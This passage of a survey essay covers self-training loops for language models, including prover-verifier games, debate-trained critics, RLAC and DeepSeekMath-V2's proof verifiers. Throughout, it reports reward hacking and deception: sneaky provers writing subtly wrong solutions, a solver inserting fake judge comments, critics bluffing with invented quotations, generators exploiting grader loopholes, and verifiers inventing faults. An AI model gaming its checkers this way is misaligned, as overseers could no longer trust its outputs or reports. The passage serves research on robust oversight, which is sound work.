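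In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced the 5% leak. By step 500, test accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, the leak did much more damage when it started later. If each setting had only one run, ordinary variation between runs might explain the difference, and the exact thresholds would also be uncertain.

On Python tasks, with no filter and a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself, the collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward depended on Python's output than when it depended on the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this counterintuitive result the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver can reach agreement more easily.

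The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing how fast two runs reached the same result. In the artificial language, the solver whose proposer had access to the truth finished at 0.38 and the other solver at 0.18, so that access seems to have limited the damage there. Pu and colleagues also say in their introduction that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which conflicts with the explanation. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer the truth does not protect a solver that is rewarded for agreement.

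### How much the filter settles

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the filter and that researchers have focused too much on designing better rewards. They write that every reward they tested was stable with a strict filter, but that no reward was enough for stability without one.

But the filter is an outside check, because it uses Python to test whether each program runs and gives repeatable output. The experiments show that an outside check on the tasks can sometimes replace one on the answers, which is useful because it is often easier to establish that a question has a definite answer than to find the answer. They do not show that a loop can work without either check. R-Zero's questions are in ordinary language, so there is no interpreter to filter them.

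The collapse on DAPO also conflicts with the claim that a strict filter is enough. People wrote its competition problems and gave them definite answers, so a filter for well-posed questions would have kept nearly all of them.

Pu and colleagues may have stopped too early to see the same failure. Their solver produced at most about 90,000 answers in a run (700 × 8 × 16), while the model trained on DAPO produced between 200,000 and 300,000 before its accuracy peaked. Their training also penalised drift from the base model ten times as heavily. The filter might therefore have only delayed a collapse under the agreement reward. Longer runs with a weaker penalty would help show whether it did.

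The filter also does nothing to keep the proposer producing novel tasks. Late in the strict runs, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training pool. In the best Python run, the model did most of its learning in the first 160 steps, then improved slowly by practising on old tasks until about step 440. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, which would reintroduce human choices.

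### Verifiers and hints

Several fixes from 2026 are meant to replace the vote with a better source of feedback. CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the generator, and the verifier's accuracy rose from about 55% to over 85%. That average doesn't show whether the verifier prevents collapse, because a verifier can be accurate overall and still miss many of the errors that matter most, the wrong answers on which the model agrees with itself.

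*G-Zero* (2026) targets open-ended tasks, such as writing and advice, where voting is of little use because answers rarely match word for word. According to Chu and colleagues, the proposer writes hints, which the method uses to build pairs of answers in which one should be better than the other. The solver then trains to prefer the better one. The method relies on the assumption that a hint improves an answer, rather than on an outside source of truth. That assumption is plausible when the hint contains something the solver missed, but a misleading hint would teach the solver a mistake.

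When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's scores peaked in the second round, up 2.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 1.3 on open-ended ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became slightly worse on both. They were comparing G-Zero with their own method, but they kept G-Zero's original training settings and report that the two changes they tried made it worse.

### J-Zero and its judge

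Chu and colleagues' own method, J-Zero, adds a judge that gives every answer a numerical score. The proposer learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, with a penalty for near-duplicate tasks. The solver learns to score well. Training uses the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, since those leave the most room to improve.

A fixed judge limits this process because its scores stop being informative once the solver's answers differ only in ways the judge cannot detect. J-Zero therefore also trains the judge in every round. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers and infer which answer is better from how the model produced them.

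In half of the pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer is labelled as better because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into a few smaller ones, the solver does each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

For a task $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and other answer $y^-$, the judge $J$ trains to reduce

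$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the judge scores the answers equally and 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the assumptions behind them. Chu and colleagues tested them by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in the training, to pick the better answer in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first round, but about 66% later. It preferred the combined answers 21.1% of the time at first, more than half the time from the fourth round, and eventually 70 to 80%.

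Because the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude's choices, ignoring ties. The judge's accuracy on an independent test of judges still rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run, with the largest gains on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Splitting a task into parts helped only once the solver could do the parts reliably.

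Unlike R-Zero and G-Zero, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds. On Qwen3-4B-Base, its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. This was still a short run. The solver trained for only 15 steps per round, which makes 150 steps and about 96,000 answers in total, well below the number at which accuracy on DAPO peaked.

The judge also starts with a lot of outside knowledge. It begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to recognise which of two answers is better. "Zero data" in the paper's title means that the loop itself uses no outside tasks or labels. Training the judge matters, especially for open-ended tasks, but most of the improvement is possible without it. A version with the judge frozen still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tests and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended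 ones.

Chu and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to evaluate answers limits how far a model can improve. Their own results complicate this conclusion, because J-Zero scored higher on open-ended tasks (22.3) with a 3-billion-parameter judge than with a larger judge from the same family. The gains also depended heavily on the solver. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.4 on open-ended ones, even with the larger judge.

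A learned judge is also prone to errors that do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested a different off-the-shelf judge and found that its mistakes shared a direction across problems, because it favoured the same kinds of answer everywhere. The effect on a single update was small, with a cosine of 0.982 to the correct direction, but it could accumulate over a long run. J-Zero's judge became better at ignoring style, which should help, but Chu and colleagues do not report testing the finished judge against a new adversary, so the size of the remaining weakness is unknown.

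## Prover-verifier games, in which one player argues for wrong answers

J-Zero's judge learned from pairs in which one answer was only likely to be worse. A prover-verifier game trains the checker on harder material, because one generator is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a wrong answer. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A strong but untrusted network, the prover, sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker, trusted network, the verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, so they cooperate when yes is correct and compete when it isn't.

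### Completeness, soundness and who commits first

The game draws on interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

In the Game of 24, the claim might be that four given numbers can make 24. The prover sends an expression, and the verifier accepts it only if it is a valid solution. The prover can send a valid solution for 4, 9, 10, 13, but nothing it sends for 1, 1, 1, 1 will pass. This verifier is complete and sound. A verifier that always said yes would be complete but not sound, and one that always said no would be sound but not complete.

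A person wrote the verifier's rule in that example, but in Anil and colleagues' game the verifier has to learn one. Whether it learns a good rule depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first, half the claims are true, and the verifier can't tell which without help. The prover's loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover sends real evidence for the true claims, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of perhaps 0.99 when it sees evidence and 0.01 when it doesn't. The prover's average loss is then (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover sends the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than 0.5 and the prover's loss is 0.69, so the prover does best by giving the verifier no information.

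Suppose the verifier commits first to a rule, such as accepting only expressions that make 24. The prover's best reply is then to send a valid expression whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that, with this order of play, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound, provided the verifier can carry out such a rule. The verifier must commit before it sees the question, since otherwise its rule could just be the right answer to that question. If both players commit at once, a complete and sound rule still gives an equilibrium, but so does a verifier that ignores every message.

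In practice, training adjusts the two networks in turn, so neither commits to a fixed strategy. To test whether the verifier's rule would still work as a commitment, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier after training, then either trained the prover further or adjusted the messages directly to get a yes. The task was to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. Under both attacks, the verifier still rejected almost every false claim. Another verifier, which had trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, accepted every false claim because it had not learned to reject misleading messages.

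### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. When they trained a model on school mathematics purely for right answers, without the game, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

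In the game, a helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover tries to get wrong ones accepted. One large model plays both roles, depending on its prompt. The verifier is a much smaller model from the same family, pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation in the main experiment. In each round, a new verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The provers then train against that verifier.

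Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to give correct solutions, and the sneaky prover is meant to give wrong ones. For a correct solution that scores 0.6 above average, the helpful prover gets a reward of 0.6, and the sneaky prover would get −0.6. But the rule puts being convincing ahead of being right. The helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that scores below average, which is worse than what it would get for a wrong solution with a score of 0.6.

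Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, where the verifier's score counted only if the solution suited the prover's role. Under this reward, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky one without checking any mathematics. Similarly, a critic trained on human examples may learn only to recognise human style. A tiny classifier could distinguish the two provers throughout this training. Under the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly at all in the last.

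The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In an early solution, it adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts one from the other to get 33. In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The prover calculates 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

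The researchers tested the finished verifier from each round by training new sneaky provers against it, using three different rewards and up to 8,000 training steps. The attacks generally took longer against later verifiers. After the initial round, none succeeded against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four. The verifiers had not trained against these provers, but 8,000 steps is a fairly arbitrary limit, and in Go, further training let attackers beat defences that had stopped earlier attackers.

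Training worked poorly when the verifier was too small or too large. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have fixed either problem.

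### Judges with 45 seconds

The verifier stands in for a person, so the researchers also asked 75 people to judge solutions under the 45-second limit and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The training used no human judgment, so learning to convince a small model seems to have made the solutions clearer to people.

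The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. The time limit is also an imperfect substitute for a task beyond the judge's ability. Most people could find the slip in the paint problem with a few more minutes, but extra time might not help them with an argument they cannot follow.

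Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how completeness and soundness change when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random, and rejects it as soon as one check fails. If a bad schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements, thirty checks will all miss the problem only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$). But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, the same thirty checks will reject a perfect schedule 26% of the time. Extra checks therefore improve soundness but reduce completeness. Zhang and colleagues show that a series of small checks can still meet targets for both when one large check, with the same total effort, is too hard for a person to do reliably. They simulated the reviews with language models only, so how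 reliable people would be is still unknown.

### The price of a checkable answer

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

The game also needed an answer key, because the verifier learned from solutions already marked right or wrong and the provers' rewards depended on the same marks. The judgement of what was correct therefore came from outside the game, as it does when Python or Lean checks an answer. The verifier learned to recognise correct solutions without the key, which would be valuable if the skill carried over to questions that have no key. Kirchner and colleagues hope it will, but they trained on a single collection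 of problems and did not test this.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

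Kim and Lee's theorem resembles Anil and colleagues'. When the verifier commits first, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. For completeness, Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's correct answers, whereas Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover to be right every time. An equilibrium can therefore include a solver that gets some problems wrong, in which case the verifier rejects its wrong answers.

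They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could have lost very little accuracy. It is less clear whether its explanations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second round's verifier than the first's, which is encouraging, but there were only two rounds and no human judges. The 22.3% may also overstate the tax. Kim and Lee note that the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor score.

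### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge in Kirchner and colleagues' game sees one solution at a time, and no opponent points out its flaws. Their game is closer to consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) compared debate with consultancy using models that handle both images and text, and found that judges were consistently more accurate with debate.

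A judge that does well in a debate may still be a poor source of rewards, because a model trained on those rewards can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model acted as both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked the answers. A weaker model with frozen weights judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

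Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
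| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. The judge solved only about 67% of the problems on its own, so it trained a solver better than itself both with and without the critic.

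The critic did not reliably argue for the truth. In one version, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But conceding brought little reward, and late in training the critic rarely did it. In preliminary runs with no word limit, it won almost every exchange because its very long arguments swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless something restricts them.

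Weakening the judge further made the critic's behaviour worse. When the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in under fifty words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, but its replies also became more aggressive, with bold text and accusations.

Other results on debate are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In a 2026 experiment similar to Kenton and colleagues' own, Wells and colleagues saw the solver become more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments' results partly to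 Wells and colleagues' easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training.

Debate also protects the judge only while the critic is present. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier learns from the attacks, but Kenton and colleagues' judge is just as easy to fool after training as it was before.

### RLAC and the single accusation

A critic gains less from bluffing if something other than persuasion decides who wins. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026), the critic names one specific error in the generator's output, and an outside validator checks only that point. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

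One check can be enough because an output is fully correct only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. The game therefore has the same form as adversarial training:

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;P(\text{output passes the check that the critic names})$$

If a short biography makes 27 factual claims and three are false, a critic that picks one claim at random finds a false one a ninth of the time. The generator then receives an average reward of 0.89, close to the 1 it would receive for a perfect biography. If the critic always finds a false claim, the generator receives zero. The better the critic, the larger the difference in reward between a flawed biography and a perfect one.

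Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies. The validator was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and ArmoRM, a trained model that gives the whole text one score.

| Method | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
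| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's clearest advantage is that it needed less than a fifth as many checks. It is only slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS, and its biographies contain slightly fewer true claims. FactScore was both the validator and the test, so a false claim that FactScore accepts would count as true in training and in the results.

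The gains were smaller in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with RLAC, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran fixed sets of tests. RLAC used about 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, while the other method used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million runs.

The validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, training lowered a smaller model's share of true claims from 61.9% to 60.7%. With a frozen critic, the share of true claims reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning, but the generator got there by writing less. It made 17.8 true claims per biography, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug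 fell from 42.3% to 33.9% during training.

### What a hostile player adds

Ordinary training also produces wrong answers for a checker to learn from, but few of them look right. A hostile player searches for the ones that do. This can matter a lot, since the verifier trained only on honest messages accepted every false claim once an attacker tried to fool it.

A prover may not need a hostile role to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no assigned role, rewarded only by the verifier's score. In each round it eventually learned to write convincing wrong solutions through reward hacking, and the next verifier was trained on them. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, so much of the benefit to the verifier may come from training any prover hard to maximize the verifier's score. The pilot study found no significant change in how well people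 judged this prover's solutions, so the separate roles may still matter for making correct solutions clear.

Training on one kind of attack did not reliably protect against others. The researchers took verifiers from the version without roles and attacked them using the two rewards that involve a sneaky prover. Robustness increased in some cases but not in others. A verifier learns from the errors its opponent finds, and an opponent with a different reward may find different ones.

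The rules prevent the hostile player from attacking some faults. RLAC's critic can challenge only what a biography says, so it cannot object when a biography omits the most important fact about its subject. With a frozen critic, the generator exploited this by making fewer claims. A critic that keeps learning reduced the problem in these experiments, but the payoff still does not penalize omissions.

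## DeepSeekMath-V2 and the problem of keeping the checker ahead

Kirchner and colleagues could retrain their verifier on each new trick because an answer key showed which solutions were wrong. Proofs in ordinary language have no such key. Lean cannot check them as they stand, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps before it are valid. So a trained model has to check them, and its judgments tend to become less reliable as the generator improves.

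*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. One checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. If half of each generator's answers were right and the checker accepted 90% of those, about 74% of the answers it accepted from the weak generator would be right. For the strong generator, the figure would be about 52%, barely above the 50% that were right before checking.

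Training makes this worse, because the generator learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker passed any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". The generator's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that checker errors a generator can learn to trigger may stall or ruin its learning, even if they are rare at first.

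*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tracked this process step by step, training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt. In every repeated run, training against one of the damaged checkers left the model with less true reward than training on the exact score.

The checker therefore has to keep learning too. This requires correct labels for the answers it currently grades incorrectly, which are usually the hardest to label.

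### Teaching a model to mark proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to solve this problem for mathematical proofs with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek began with 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

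The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and predicts the expert's score. If the expert gave $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its answer follows the required format.

With this reward, a verifier can learn to predict scores while inventing the faults that supposedly justify them. Suppose the expert gave the proof 0.5 because its fourth step has a small gap. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but objects to the second step, which is valid, earns the full reward.

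Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, the meta-verifier. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, judging whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these marks, and its own mark, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

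An analysis that gives the right score for an invented reason now gets no reward if the meta-verifier marks it 0. Checking an alleged fault is also easier than finding one in a long proof, so training can exploit a second generation-verification gap.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier was trained to raise this score, so the increase is weak evidence of better analysis. The accuracy of its predicted proof scores did not change. Better analyses would still be useful, because the generator relies on them to repair its proofs.

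*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) later used a similar reward, based on agreement with expert analysis. Its checker, which accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes approve it, clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out test.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

The generator earns the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore added a reward for self-assessment. If $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the generator's own, the full reward for a properly formatted answer is

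$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table gives the reward when the self-assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for labelling a failed proof as wrong than for labelling it as correct, and a much higher reward for a proof that the verifier accepts. It therefore does best if it finds and fixes its mistakes before giving its final answer.

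In the second row, the verifier misses a fatal flaw, and the generator's reward falls from 1 to 0.76 if it reports the flaw. The scheme rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated this work. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many separate analyses. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier assessed that analysis several times, and the fault counted as real if most of the assessments confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

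Running a weak checker many times can make it much more likely to catch a fault. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. The checker can then train on that finding as a label and learn to find similar faults in fewer attempts.

But analyses by one model are not really independent. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, all 64 analyses will miss it. A proof with that fault then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the fault.

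This process replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give a rate. Continued human checks would be sensible. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward from the verifier rose while correctness fell. A correction based on audits of some answers reversed the trend.

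DeepSeekMath-V2's generator and verifier help each other more than they compete. In each round, the generator's training starts from the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier's training starts from a model that combines proof writing and proof checking. The verifier is rewarded for matching labels and gets no reward when the generator fails. No model is trained to argue for wrong answers, as the sneaky prover is. The generator can still gain reward from the verifier's mistakes, so some adversarial pressure remains.

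Human experts set the standard throughout. They scored the first proofs and the first analyses, and the automatic labels extend those judgments to new proofs. People also supplied the problems, and the written scoring rules define what counts as a good proof.

### Who marked the results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the final proofs for the contests, and the system's own verifier marked those for two other tests.

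| Test | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on a fifth |
| Putnam 2024 | experts | 118 of 120 points |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school contest | its own verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
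| IMO 2024 shortlist | its own verifier | better scores with more revision |

The expert-marked results are strong evidence of ability. The best human score on that Putnam was 90, and for every contest problem the system fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 analyses. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy this series of verifiers and the other two models had not.

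Model graders can give higher scores than experts do, even when the graders were not part of the training. Experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 difficult problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a different DeepSeek model graded the system on that part and gave it a mean score of 73.8.

### How later systems have done

DeepSeekMath-V2's IMO result is no longer exceptional. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score at that year's IMO in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to the same article. An investor reported perfect scores for four more systems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents marked those four, while the two Chinese entries went through the IMO's own marking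 process.

We can learn more about the checker from an NVIDIA system, because it closely follows DeepSeekMath-V2's training and search. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the system officially scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal cutoff. They trained it without DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for self-assessment, so that reward may not be essential.

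The system's own verifier and a separate jury of three models from other companies had each estimated about 32 points. The official graders gave full marks on four problems, worth 28 points, and one point each on the other two. The verifier and the jury must therefore each have given the last two proofs about four points in total. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". The error was small, and neither proof had passed the system's acceptance test, which requires full marks in all 16 judgments by two versions of the model.

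They also evaluated that test on 300 proofs, treating the jury's verdict as correct. The test accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When they required only 14 of the 16 judgments to agree, it accepted 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. The strict rule makes sense during a search because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a rejected correct proof can stay in the pool and be considered again.

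One of the accepted proofs was completely wrong because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument. All 16 judgments gave it full marks, as did eight more from a third version of the model. More votes from closely related models would probably not have exposed the error. The true false-acceptance rate may also be above 1.1%, since the jury itself scored the two Olympiad proofs too high.

A generator can find such blind spots without any training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a solver model revised its proofs in response to a grader's comments. On 28 of the 30 advanced IMO-ProofBench problems, the solver produced a proof that got full marks from the grader five times in a row. Most of these proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions. They use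 "cognitive well" for the state in which revision settles on a wrong proof that both solver and grader accept.

Their remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model that never see the persuasive argument around it. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its opposite. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems at about $9 each. They estimate that DeepSeekMath-V2 cost up to $3,000 per problem. The 87.6% came from a model grading with access to human reference solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 61.9% the experts gave. In two runs with older Gemini models, though, that grader agreed closely with human experts.

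### Noncommittal scores and empty answers

In *V1* (March 2026), Singh, Li and colleagues trained one language model to write programs and to judge them. As a verifier, the model sees two programs for the same problem and scores each, and the researchers convert each score to a value between 0 and 1. Tests determine which programs are correct. Singh and colleagues describe two ways this joint training can collapse.

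A verifier that can't yet judge programs may learn to score them all 0.5. If its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the truth, which is 0 or 1, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. Random guesses of 0 or 1 earn the same on average, but their rewards vary much more, so the verifier has little incentive to make them. Singh and colleagues therefore reward it only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a random guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average.

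Training could similarly push DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier toward always predicting 0.5. If experts gave scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, this would earn $R_{\text{score}}$ = 0.67 on average, compared with 0.5 for always predicting 0. Shao and colleagues report no such collapse, possibly because the meta-verifier also checks whether the faults justify the score.

In the other collapse, the generator may drift towards writing empty programs, even though it earns no reward for them from the tests. Empty programs are easy to judge, so the verifier can earn its full reward by scoring two of them 0, and the same weights play both roles. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

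On three sets of programming problems, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher with both safeguards than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the verifier on the generator's latest programs also worked better than training it on a fixed set written by the starting model, which supports the idea that a checker has to keep up with its generator.

### Giving the evaluator a lasting lead

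In joint training, empty answers can earn reward because the two roles' rewards are not opposed. A proposal called oversight leagues would make training a zero-sum contest between an agent and an evaluator, and then favour the evaluator. It assumes that a capable enough agent can exploit any fixed evaluator, and that even a brief lead could let the agent secure a permanent advantage. The evaluator should therefore always stay ahead, but only slightly, so that the agent can still learn from it.

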